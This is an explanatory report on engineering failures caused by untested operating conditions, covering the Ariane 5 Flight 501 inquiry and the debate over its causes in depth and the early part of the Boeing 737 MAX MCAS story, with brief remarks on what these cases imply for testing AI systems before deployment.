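# Engineering failures from untested operating conditions: Ariane 5 Flight 501, the Boeing 737 MAX, Knight Capital and what they imply for AI deployment

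## What testing covers and what it leaves out

People use systems under conditions that engineers did not test. This usually does no harm, but it occasionally causes a disaster, and the official investigations of a few such disasters are detailed enough to show what the tests left out. Artificial intelligence (AI) has the same gap, because developers test a model on a limited set of tasks before the public uses it for many others.

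The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance units ran software from the older Ariane 4, and the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), found that nobody had tested them on the new rocket's trajectory. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings set off an automatic function that pushed the nose down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had rehearsed that movement with pilots in a simulator, but without the sensor fault or the alarms that came with it. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading in August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had left new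 code off one of eight servers, which still held an old function that the firm had altered in 2005 and not retested.

In all three cases, nobody had tested the failed part or function in the particular use that broke it. The supplier of the rocket's guidance unit had, however, tested it in a harsher environment than Ariane 5 would provide. The common summary of such cases, that thoroughly tested components failed, is therefore half right at best.

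### Operating conditions and the tested range

A hypothetical manufacturer builds a lift for eight people. For a month, its technicians ride it in a test tower, alone or in pairs, and complete 10,000 trips without a fault. The lift then goes into an office block. On the first Monday, eight people step in and the car sinks well below floor level.

The lift's *operating conditions* are everything about its use that can affect its behaviour: the load, the buttons people press, the temperature of the shaft, the settings of the controller, how long it runs, and the passengers themselves. The *tested range* is the set of conditions that the tests actually exercised. Here it stops at the weight of two technicians, and another 10,000 trips with the same two technicians would not have moved it. (Even within the tested range, a record without failures proves less than its length suggests, for statistical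 reasons.)

Engineers cannot test every operating condition. If ten features of a lift's use matter and each has only ten levels worth telling apart, there are ten billion combinations, and testing one per second would take about 317 years. So they choose what to test based on what they believe about future use. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, accordingly asks teams to understand the limits of their tests and the assumptions behind them.

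### Testing parts, testing wholes, and checking the specification

A *component test* checks one part of a system while the rest is absent or simulated. An engineer might put the lift's control computer on a bench and feed it a recording of a car's changing height. The computer sends motor commands, but they don't affect the next reading because the recording is fixed.

In a *closed-loop system test*, the real parts run together, and each part's output affects what the others receive next. The command turns the motor, the motor moves the car, the rope stretches under the load, and the sensor sends the new height back to the computer. If the computer overcorrects for the stretch, the car bobs up and down at the fourth floor, which the recording could not have shown.

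Closed-loop tests cost more, and some parts cannot be fully included in them on the ground. The Lions report accepts that engineers may then substitute a simulated part, provided someone first checks carefully that earlier tests covered everything the substitution leaves out. This check is easy to neglect because the system testers and the component team can each reasonably assume that the other did it.

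At every level, testers need something to test against, usually the *specification*, which is the written statement of what a component must do and under which conditions. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines "verification" as proving that a product meets each requirement in the specification. It defines "validation" as showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions and with typical users in mind.

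The lift example shows why engineers need both verification and validation. If the specification calls for eight passengers and the technicians test the lift with only two, verification is incomplete, and anyone who compares the test log with the specification can see that. If the specification wrongly calls for two passengers, the same tests complete the verification. Further tests written from that specification won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to visit the office block to find out how many people the lift needs to carry.

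A *restriction on use* is a declared limit beyond which a component is not known to work, such as the maximum load posted inside a lift. Declaring the limit lets people who never met the testers learn what the testers know. Lions wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

They matter most in reuse, when a component built for one system is put into another, often because of its earlier record. Suppose a contractor takes the lift's winch from a small block of flats, where it has worked for ten years, and installs it in a hospital, where lifts carry beds, equipment and staff. The winch's ten-year record is accurate but nearly irrelevant to the hospital. NASA warns teams against relying on a reused product's "pedigree" in a different system, and calls for requalification, a new round of formal testing, where the new environment is more extreme. Earlier tests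 may still count, but only if the paperwork shows that they met equivalent requirements, including those for the environment. Reuse can avoid full requalification when the parts, the environment and the operation are all the same, but much of that saving is lost if any of them changes.

### Four ways to leave the tested range

The simplest kind of untested condition is a new environment, where the system stays the same but its surroundings or inputs change. For example, technicians test a lift in a heated tower, and the owner installs it in an open car park where the grease stiffens in January. Ariane 5 was a new environment for the guidance units reused from Ariane 4 because it gained horizontal speed faster than the earlier rocket.

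A new combination of parts can cause problems even when every part stays within the limits its maker tested. For example, a building's owner might fit a lift with a stronger door motor that draws a surge of current just as the brake needs power, even though the motor and the brake each pass their own tests. NASA treats checking for such problems as part of integration, in which engineers assemble the parts and look for harmful behaviour caused by their interactions, including interactions with human operators.

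Operating conditions can also change through configuration or duration, even if nobody moves the system or adds anything to it. For example, a technician might update the software in only one of two lifts that share a lobby. Or a lift's controller might count trips in a memory slot that holds numbers up to 32,767. At 200 trips a day, the count would reach that limit after 164 days, but a month of testing would cover less than a third of it. Knight Capital's failure was one of configuration. The seven servers with the new code handled the orders correctly, but the eighth had not been updated.

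People may respond differently from what the designers assumed. Suppose a lift sounds a buzzer when it is overloaded, and its maker expects the last person in to step out. Technicians testing it always do, because they know what the buzzer means, but office workers may not recognise it and wait for the doors to close. The NTSB found a similar mismatch on the 737 MAX, where three crews faced with unintended nose-down commands reacted in different ways, none of which matched the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment.

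Failures often belong under more than one of these headings. A reused part, for instance, tends to encounter a new environment and other new components at the same time. The headings are still useful because they call for different tests. Giving a single component new inputs may be enough to expose a problem with the environment, while a bad combination calls for a closed-loop system test. To check configuration, engineers must inspect the installed machines, since the laboratory copy probably has the right software. Assumptions about people need a trial with people who have not been told what will go wrong.

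### What different kinds of evidence can show

Investigators of a single failure are very good at establishing how it happened, because they can recover the wreckage, read the logs and rerun the software. The Ariane board reproduced the chain of events by feeding the flight's actual trajectory to the guidance software in a simulation. But a single investigation cannot establish how common such failures are. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events and describes a tension between reaching an agreed interpretation and reaching a correct one.

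The purpose of an investigation also affects what its report covers. Under its terms of reference, the Ariane board had to examine whether the tests had been appropriate, so its report covers them at length. The SEC was enforcing a rule on brokers' risk controls, so its order focuses on the controls Knight lacked. The order also settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

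Surveys of many failures show how common each kind is, but only among recorded failures, and the counts depend on how the researchers sorted them. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how often systems fail, gives exact answers about what a test record justifies, but only if future use resembles the use in the record, which is in doubt here.

In experiments on AI models, researchers can change one condition, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes, which accident investigators cannot do. The settings are usually small and artificial, though. The record of released AI systems involves real users and real consequences, but outsiders seldom know exactly what the developer tested or how many similar uses went well.

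### Hindsight and the missing successes

Accident investigators already know the outcome when they write their reports, and they mostly write about cases that ended badly. More careful investigation can only partly correct these weaknesses.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, measured how being told an outcome changes people's judgement of its probability. He gave students short accounts of historical episodes and therapy cases, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the result. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.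 For a war between British and Gurkha forces, the average estimated probability of a British victory was 33.8 percent among students who were not told the result and 57.2 percent among those told that the British had won.

Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter to students. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution from their setbacks than students who read that the Gurkhas had won. When Fischhoff asked another class to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the students overestimated what they would have known without being told.

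These were students with a page of text, and a professional investigator has much more information. But once the rocket has exploded, an untested part mentioned in an old memo looks like a warning, even though it was one item among many beforehand. Lions noted that reviewers on a programme of Ariane's size successfully deal with thousands of potential problems.

Hindsight affects judgements about people more than facts about software. The board demonstrated that the Ariane software stops when it receives the flight's trajectory. A reader should be more careful with the claim that the engineers ought to have thought of trying that trajectory. Documents from before the failure help, because the people who wrote them did not know the outcome either.

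The amount of damage also influences how people judge a failure. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three fictitious hospital incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. Participants rated the importance of investigating on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 4.09 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 4.73 when the patient died. They also judged staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. Experts in patient safety showed the same tendencies, but less strongly. If real organisations behave this way, a failure is less likely to be investigated when it does no harm, although investigators may be able to learn just as much from it.

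*Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports* (Holloway and Johnson, 2006) describes a study of 114 major NTSB reports. Of these, 80 percent cited at least one organisational cause, and about 62 percent cited an individual's action or inaction. These findings give little support to the idea that NTSB investigators simply blame whoever was at the controls.

Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the cases in this report were chosen for having failed. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) started from the premise that airline crews make errors and meet threats, such as bad weather or a malfunction, every day, and helped to develop audits of normal flights. When IranAir first ran such an audit, 73 percent of the flights involved at least one threat, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Finding a threat on a flight that crashed therefore explains little by itself,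 since most flights that landed safely had one too. Similarly, systems probably operate outside their tested range all the time without failing, and hardly anyone records it.

Accident reports alone cannot show that designers and operators tend to underestimate very improbable dangers, because overestimating a danger causes no accident and so produces no report. Holloway and Johnson argued that this tendency exists, and they may be right, but their evidence was a list of accidents, including the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

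The 737 MAX is a rare example of such a missing case. *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019), testimony to the US Senate by the NTSB's then chairman, reports that the aircraft in the first crash had shown the same sensor discrepancy on its previous flight. A different crew disconnected the automatic nose-down commands, flew on and landed. If the next crew had done the same, the episode would probably have remained an entry in a maintenance log.

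## Ariane 5 Flight 501: the inquiry and the dispute over its cause

The European Space Agency's retrospective *Ariane 5 bows out in style* (2023) describes Ariane 5 as essentially an all-new rocket, whereas the four Arianes before it were closely related to one another. Ariane 5 did, however, reuse guidance units from Ariane 4. The first Ariane 5 left Kourou in French Guiana on the morning of 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites and no crew. Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and the delay to the programme at a year.

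ESA and the French space agency, CNES, appointed a nine-member inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which started on 13 June and reported on 19 July. Searchers had recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad. This helped greatly because the radio link could carry fault details only from whichever unit failed first. The board read out the units' memories, examined the code and reproduced the failure in a simulation. Lions considered the technical chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt, and the board's critics accepted it too. The critics disagreed with the board about which part of the chain to call the cause, and so about what other engineers should change.

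### From the guidance units to the break-up

A rocket's computer needs data on which way the rocket is pointing in order to steer it. On Ariane 5 this data came from an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own small computer. The unit calculated angles and velocities and sent them to the main computer, which swivelled the nozzles of the main engine and the two solid boosters. The rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran as a backup, and the main computer would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

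The spare unit stopped working 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit then sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, a string of bits describing the fault. The computer treated those bits as flight data, which implied a large orientation error that did not exist, and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the boosters began to tear away. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

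Nothing had broken inside either inertial unit. Both had shut down because of one calculation, and the rocket no longer needed its result.

### A launch-pad function running in flight

Before lift-off, an inertial unit uses gravity to determine which way is down and the Earth's rotation to determine which way is north. This procedure, called alignment, assumes that the launcher is standing still in a known position. Once the launcher moves, the software treats the movement as sensor error, and its results become meaningless.

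Ariane 4's engineers nevertheless had a reason to keep the alignment function running into the flight. The inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before launch, and five seconds before launch the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If the countdown stopped between those two points, the launch team wanted to restart it quickly, without a fresh alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. The function therefore kept running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control. If there was no hold, the function continued after liftoff until the 50 seconds ended. The feature was useful only once on Ariane 4, on Flight 33 in 1989.

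Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it for "commonality" between the two rockets. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before the ignition command, so the feature would have switched itself off 47 seconds after the command. The units failed about ten seconds before that.

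### How the number overflowed

While it ran, the alignment function calculated horizontal bias, an indicator of alignment precision that depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 early in the flight and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

The software stored horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that works like scientific notation and can hold very large values. It then converted the number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only be a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. If the number is too large to convert, the processor raises an exception, a signal that the program cannot continue normally.

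Some invented numbers show why the problem never appeared on Ariane 4. Suppose that horizontal bias starts at zero and, on Ariane 4, grows by 220 every second after lift-off. When the alignment function stops 40 seconds into the flight, the value is 8,800, little more than a quarter of the limit, and further launches would not raise it. Now suppose that on Ariane 5 it grows five times as fast, by 1,100 a second. After 29 seconds it is 31,900, still within the limit, but a second later it is 33,000 and the conversion fails. The spare unit is running the same program and measuring the same motion, so it reaches the limit at almost the same moment.

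### Four protected variables and three unprotected ones

The programmers had analyzed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of causing this type of error when the software converted them to integers. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because checks take processor time and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 percent for the unit's computer.

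They left three variables unprotected because they reasoned that each had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias. Lions found that nobody had fully analysed the values it could take if the alignment function ran after lift-off, and found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check. The conclusion happened to be correct for Ariane 4 because the rocket couldn't reach the limit in the time available.

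Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, so it could not be blamed on a single careless programmer. The source code did not refer directly to their justification. Nobody had meant to hide it, but it was in a large body of project documents where outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial units, which the board considered more important than the missing analysis. The supplier therefore had no written requirement that the units work on that trajectory. The board did not record the partners' reasons, so it is unclear whether they made a considered trade-off or just assumed that Ariane 5 was similar enough to Ariane 4.

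### The tests that would have exposed the fault

The supplier tested the component under harsh conditions but never simulated Ariane 5's countdown and flight. A test bench cannot reproduce the long, strong acceleration of a launch, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. Lions concluded that such a test, by the supplier or at acceptance, would have exposed the failure.

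That claim is about a test that was never run, but the board's simulation of the actual flight is unusually good evidence for it. A test before launch would have used the predicted trajectory, which should have been very similar to the actual one until the units stopped, because the flight had gone to plan up to that point.

There was a second opportunity at the prime contractor's simulation facility. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, including some with abnormal atmospheric conditions and some with equipment failures. The simulations used many of the real parts but not the inertial units, whose output came from software models. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement issued with the inquiry's findings, the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. Engineers did connect a real unit for some other tests, but only to check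 its wiring and its basic communication with the main computer.

The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial gyroscope and accelerometer signals through a test connector. In 1992 the project dropped this plan, for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by their own component tests.
- The facility's electronics could not generate signals precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation software.
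- Engineers could simulate a failing unit only with a model, because real equipment cannot be made to fail in the required ways.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which complicated the connection and might reduce precision further.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The engineers could have shown the navigation's accuracy separately, by analysis and computer simulation. A somewhat inaccurate test with the real units would still have shown whether they worked as part of this rocket.

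Three of the reasons concerned the simulator and remain reasonable in hindsight. The argument that the units were already qualified depended on the component tests, which had never included the Ariane 5 trajectory. The supplier had not tested for it because the specification did not mention it, and the system engineers relied on the supplier's tests. The programme's reviewers also missed the gap. The board called the review process a contributory factor but acknowledged that design errors of this kind are hard to spot.

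### Why the spare unit did not help

The overflow occurred in an unnecessary calculation and need not have destroyed the rocket, but the units' specification required them to shut down after any exception. Each unit had to report the failure, store the details in memory and stop its processor. It could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation from scratch was too difficult.

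Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to an identical backup is a reasonable way to deal with a random hardware fault. Suppose, for example, that each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. If the breakdowns are independent, both units fail on only one flight in a million.

The calculation does not hold when both units contain the same design error. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the software has an error that this trajectory will trigger, adding an identical unit leaves the chance at one in 1,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when redundant parts fail for the same reason. On Flight 501, switching to the spare would not have helped even if it had survived a few seconds longer, because it was performing the same calculation.

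Lions traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of dealing only with random hardware failures. The programme also treated software as correct until it was shown to be at fault. The board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods can show that it is correct. It did not blame the supplier for the rule, because the supplier had followed the specification.

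On this reading, the remedy is to design for software errors that nobody has found yet. A unit that hits an exception should confine the effects to the task where the exception occurred and keep sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation. That would very probably have saved Flight 501, because the faulty task was no longer needed and the unit could have carried on without it. As a general rule it is riskier, because an exception in the orientation calculation itself might leave a unit sending wrong numbers as if they were valid, and the designers would need some way for the main computer to recognise them.

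### The argument for contracts

The board concluded that "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial units caused the loss of guidance. Software engineers soon began to argue about what kind of errors these were.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, attributed the failure to a "reuse specification error", meaning that the engineers had reused software without a precise statement of what it required. They saw no incompetence or outrageous mismanagement, since the programme had systematic procedures for documentation and validation. They did not think it was really a testing error either, because nobody can test everything.

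Design by Contract is a method for writing such statements into the program. Each routine has a precondition, which the code calling it must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees. Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition for the conversion routine stating that the horizontal bias must not exceed a named maximum. This puts the restriction on use in the code, where the next team will find it. Their example is in Eiffel, a programming language designed around contracts. Meyer had created Eiffel and his company, ISE, promoted it, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

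Jézéquel and Meyer thought that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. Programs can check contracts automatically during testing, which might have caught the error. Programmers can also leave the checks on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the Ariane project would have spared the processor time. Their argument relied mainly on people reading the contracts. They thought a competent quality team would have compared every call with the routine's precondition and noticed that the Ariane 5 software did not satisfy it.

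In a letter to the magazine *Computer*, which had published the article, the software consultant Tom DeMarco agreed with its argument and added that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem. His added claim is hard to reconcile with the inquiry, which had described a feasible ground test that would have caught it.

Jézéquel and Meyer also argued that the original analysis was right for Ariane 4 and became wrong only on Ariane 5. The inquiry board agreed that the overflow could not happen on Ariane 4, but it had found the analysis incomplete even for that rocket. This matters for Jézéquel and Meyer's proposal because a programmer who has not worked out a variable's range may not realise that it needs a precondition.

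### Garlington's objections and the replies

Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, wrote the most detailed reply. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he examined the steps by which a contract was supposed to have saved the rocket and found several that could have failed.

He first pointed out errors in the proposed precondition. It applied to a routine that converted one integer to another, but the failure occurred when the software converted a floating-point number to an integer, before the check would have run. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too.

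Even the upper limit is easy to get wrong, because software often rescales a quantity to use the full range of the available integers. In Garlington's example, the range from −25 to 25 maps onto the 16-bit range, so a value of 20 becomes 26,214. The upper limit checked before conversion should then be 25. If a programmer instead writes 32,767, the largest signed 16-bit integer, a value of 30 passes the check and overflows when converted.

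The slip in Jézéquel and Meyer's example shows that experts can write an incomplete contract even when they already know which variable failed. It is weak evidence against the method, because the article was only two pages long and they could easily have repaired the example.

Garlington's objection about information is more damaging. Even with a correct precondition to read, a reviewer would have needed to know how large horizontal bias would become on Ariane 5. That depended on the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the unit's specification. The unit's supplier was not responsible for the whole rocket and might have lacked the expertise to work out the value. A reviewer from the prime contractor could have obtained the trajectory data, but the prime contractor had helped decide to leave it out and might not have thought to question that decision.

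Automatic checks would have had the same problem. During testing, a check on horizontal bias would fail only if somebody fed the unit a trajectory like Ariane 5's, which would have visibly shut the unit down even without the check. In flight, a failed check would raise an exception, and the unit's specification required it to shut down after any exception. The rocket would have been lost in the same way unless somebody had also changed that rule.

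Garlington also worried about switching the checks off after testing. Doing so changes the program's timing and the machine code the compiler produces, so the program that flies is not quite the one the engineers tested. He had documented cases in which compilers for Ada, the language of Ariane's inertial units, generated correct code with such checks on and incorrect code with them off. One defender of Eiffel replied that switching contracts off was trivial and left little room for error, and that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they do not trust. Neither side offered figures on how often switching checks off introduces errors.

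Garlington instead proposed an integrated system test, which could have exposed the fault without any changes to the code or any review of it. He also pointed out that engineers can record assumptions in documents or code comments without adopting a new language.

Jézéquel replied, on a web page that gathered reactions to the article, that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the crash, and that the article was meant only to interest readers in the idea. He argued that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. That is a more modest position than "probably". On the same page, the Ada advocate Robert Dewar supported clear interface requirements but found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since systematic code review or almost any extra care in this area would also have avoided the crash. Wes Groleau, an engineer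 at a defence company, thought that documenting the restrictions "might" have prevented the failure. Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, later denied having argued that using Eiffel alone would have avoided the bug.

By then the two sides largely agreed. Both wanted engineers to write down what a component needs, in a place where the next team will look. The inquiry supports this, because Lions had concluded that a declared limitation would have helped reveal the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. But somebody also has to know the conditions of the new use to compare them with the limitation, and the Ariane 5 partners had removed that information from the specification. Garlington was right that a contract alone would not have restored it.

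### Le Lann's case against blaming the software

Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought the inquiry had blamed the wrong profession. He argued that the software engineers had written a conversion that worked and had followed the specification they received. A rocket's sideways speed is a matter of physics, and in his view the system engineers, who design the computing system as a whole, were responsible for finding its possible range and making sure there was enough room to store it.

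He supported this with a thought experiment. If the designers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the rocket would have been lost in the same way, and the board would presumably have called the cause a hardware design error. Le Lann also argued that the flight would have failed even if somebody had proved every module correct, because the proofs would have shown only that the modules met an inadequate specification.

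This is a good argument against the label "software error", at least if the label means that better programmers would have prevented the loss. It is less fair to the inquiry as a whole, because the board's verdict mentioned specification errors and several of its findings concern the missing trajectory and the tests of the complete system. Le Lann also mistakenly wrote that horizontal bias determined the commands to the nozzles, whereas the board described it as an internal result of the alignment function. His point about its range still holds, because the value did depend on the rocket's velocity.

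Le Lann's most persuasive argument was about redundancy. If failed units go silent, a system needs one more unit than the number of failures it must survive, so surviving one failure takes two units. If failed units may send wrong values instead, the working units have to outvote them, so surviving one failure takes three units and surviving two takes five. Both calculations assume that some units keep working, but when a shared design error is triggered, every unit fails, however many there are. Le Lann therefore conceded that more inertial units would not have saved Flight 501.

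According to Le Lann, engineers can either prove that the system has no shared design faults or use units with different designs. Using different designs does not guarantee that the units will fail independently. Two teams working from a specification without the Ariane 5 trajectory might both have decided that 16 bits were enough, and experiments on independently written software versions have found that they sometimes fail together. Le Lann accused the board of ignoring the whole problem, but the board had warned that losing a software function was hazardous because both units ran the same software. It did not recommend units of different design.

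Le Lann's preferred remedy was to prove a system's design correct before building it. Engineers would first turn the customer's needs into a complete and unambiguous statement of the problem. They would then prove that a design solves it, and finally fill in quantities such as processor speeds and memory sizes. On Ariane 5, they would have had to list horizontal velocity as an outside influence, give its range, and state when the alignment task should stop. Le Lann believed this method would make testing the assembled system much simpler and, in theory, unnecessary.

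However, a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. Had the partners supplied Ariane 4's range of velocities, the engineers could have produced a valid proof that did not apply to Ariane 5. Le Lann hoped that a method requiring such figures would force someone to obtain them, much as Jézéquel and Meyer hoped that a visible precondition would. Because these methods had only recently emerged, he did not blame Ariane's engineers for not using one. His team had applied its version to avionics, aircraft landing systems and nuclear safety systems, but he did not compare those projects with ones that used ordinary methods.

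### How much each remedy requires people to foresee

Most of these remedies could have prevented the loss of Flight 501, so the accident does not show which of them is best in general. They differ in how much someone would have had to know beforehand.

A contract or a proof works only if an engineer identifies horizontal velocity as important and obtains the right figures for the new rocket. Switching off the alignment function at lift-off requires less knowledge, because somebody has to ask whether the function is still needed but doesn't have to realise that it could overflow. A closed-loop system test with the real units requires even less, because the testers only have to run the planned flight. They can find the fault without suspecting the alignment function or even knowing that it exists.

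Designers can decide to keep a unit running after an exception without knowing which fault will occur, but they must judge in advance that continuing will usually be safer than stopping. How well they judge this depends on how well they understand the function involved.

Testers can miss a fault if they do not know the planned flight. The Ariane 5 testers knew it and had already simulated the trajectory many times with models of the inertial units. Omitting the test was therefore a clearer lapse than omitting the precondition, because stating the precondition depended on somebody noticing a problem that several organisations had dismissed.

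### The recommendations and what the programme changed

The board made 14 recommendations, which included switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running only the software needed during flight. It called for complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible, and for trajectory data in both the specifications and the test requirements. It also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data.

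The Lions board also asked engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and to check those assumptions against the equipment's restrictions on use. It recommended giving the documents that justify a decision the same attention as the code. Reviews should include people from outside the project, and reviewers should examine whether arguments are sound, not just confirm that checks were done. The board also wanted clearer authority and responsibility among the companies involved.

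ESA announced that the programme would act on all the recommendations. Engineers would change how the inertial units responded to a fault, so that the processor no longer shut down, and would simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics. The agency also promised deliberate overlap between tests at successive levels, from individual equipment to the complete system. Overlap costs money because engineers test some things twice, but it makes it less likely that something goes untested because one team wrongly assumed another had covered it. Equipment suppliers would tell system engineers how their units behaved in normal use and in failure, and system engineers would tell suppliers how the rocket would use the units.

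### Ariane 5's later flights

The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997. CNES (2023) counts it as the rocket's first success, although it left a satellite in a lower orbit than planned. The third flight, on 21 October 1998, completed the rocket's qualification.

Some later Ariane 5 failures also involved conditions that ground tests had not reproduced. After trouble with the upper stage on Flight 142 in 2001, investigators recommended changes to the engine's ignition and test benches that would duplicate flight conditions more closely, according to ESA's *Plan drawn up to meet recommendations of enquiry into Flight 142*. In December 2002, the first flight of a more powerful version, Ariane 5 ECA, also failed. Spaceflight Now's *Inquiry board submits findings* gives the most probable cause as a combination of cracked cooling tubes in the engine nozzle and an incomplete definition of the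 loads on the engine in flight. The investigators noted that those loads would be difficult to simulate on the ground.

Ariane 5 then flew 82 missions in a row without a failure, from April 2003 to December 2017. The run ended in January 2018 on Flight VA241, when both inertial units started with the same wrong azimuth, or compass direction. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that the mission required an azimuth of 70 degrees for aligning the units. The launch team used 90 degrees, the usual value for that type of mission, so the rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds and released its satellites into the wrong orbit.

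On VA241, the software was not at fault and neither unit shut down, but having two units gave no protection because both had received the same incorrect instruction. Arianespace, which sold and operated the launches, reported that its standard quality checks had missed the error. A simulator test before each launch verified most of the mission's settings, but a few could not be checked that way. ESA's inspector general welcomed a plan to improve the checks on those settings.

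Ariane 5, which launched the James Webb Space Telescope and the Rosetta comet probe, made its 117th and last flight on 5 July 2023. Todd's *Ariane 5 finale* counts seven failures, including flights that left satellites in the wrong place or damaged them on the way up. That is a success rate of 94 percent, below the original target of 98.5 percent.

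## Boeing 737 MAX: the accident investigations of a flight-control function

Unlike the engineers of the uncrewed Ariane 5, Boeing's engineers had to predict how pilots would react to a failure. They relied on 737 MAX pilots to deal with a fault in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic flight-control function. When they tested their predictions in a simulator, they left out the kind of sensor fault that later triggered MCAS on both accident flights.

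### What MCAS was for and why it repeated

The MAX is a version of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

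Boeing added MCAS to the MAX to meet the FAA's requirement that airliners handle smoothly near a stall. This software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that it flies steadily without constant pressure on the control column, but MCAS used it to change how heavy the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, considered this a new use of the stabilizer that the regulations had never accounted for (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

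MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between the two. Such sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

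Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This made sense if the nose really was too high, but when the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the measured angle stayed high however far the nose dropped, and the cycle could continue indefinitely.

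### The extension to low speeds

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, and on 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that also operated at those speeds.

In July 2015, Boeing's requirements allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The revision of 30 March 2016 raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as much. These are the figures usually given, and they are correct. They come from Boeing's own requirements documents, cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

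MCAS moved the stabilizer at up to 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, 0.6 degrees takes just over two seconds and 2.5 degrees takes just over nine, which fits the nine- and ten-second movements on the accident flights' recorders. Raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the outcome depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted, because the old limit would have stopped MCAS before most of them had time to react.

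The limit also applied to each activation separately. If MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 2 degrees, the aircraft would be half a degree out of trim when MCAS started again, and 2 degrees out after four such cycles.

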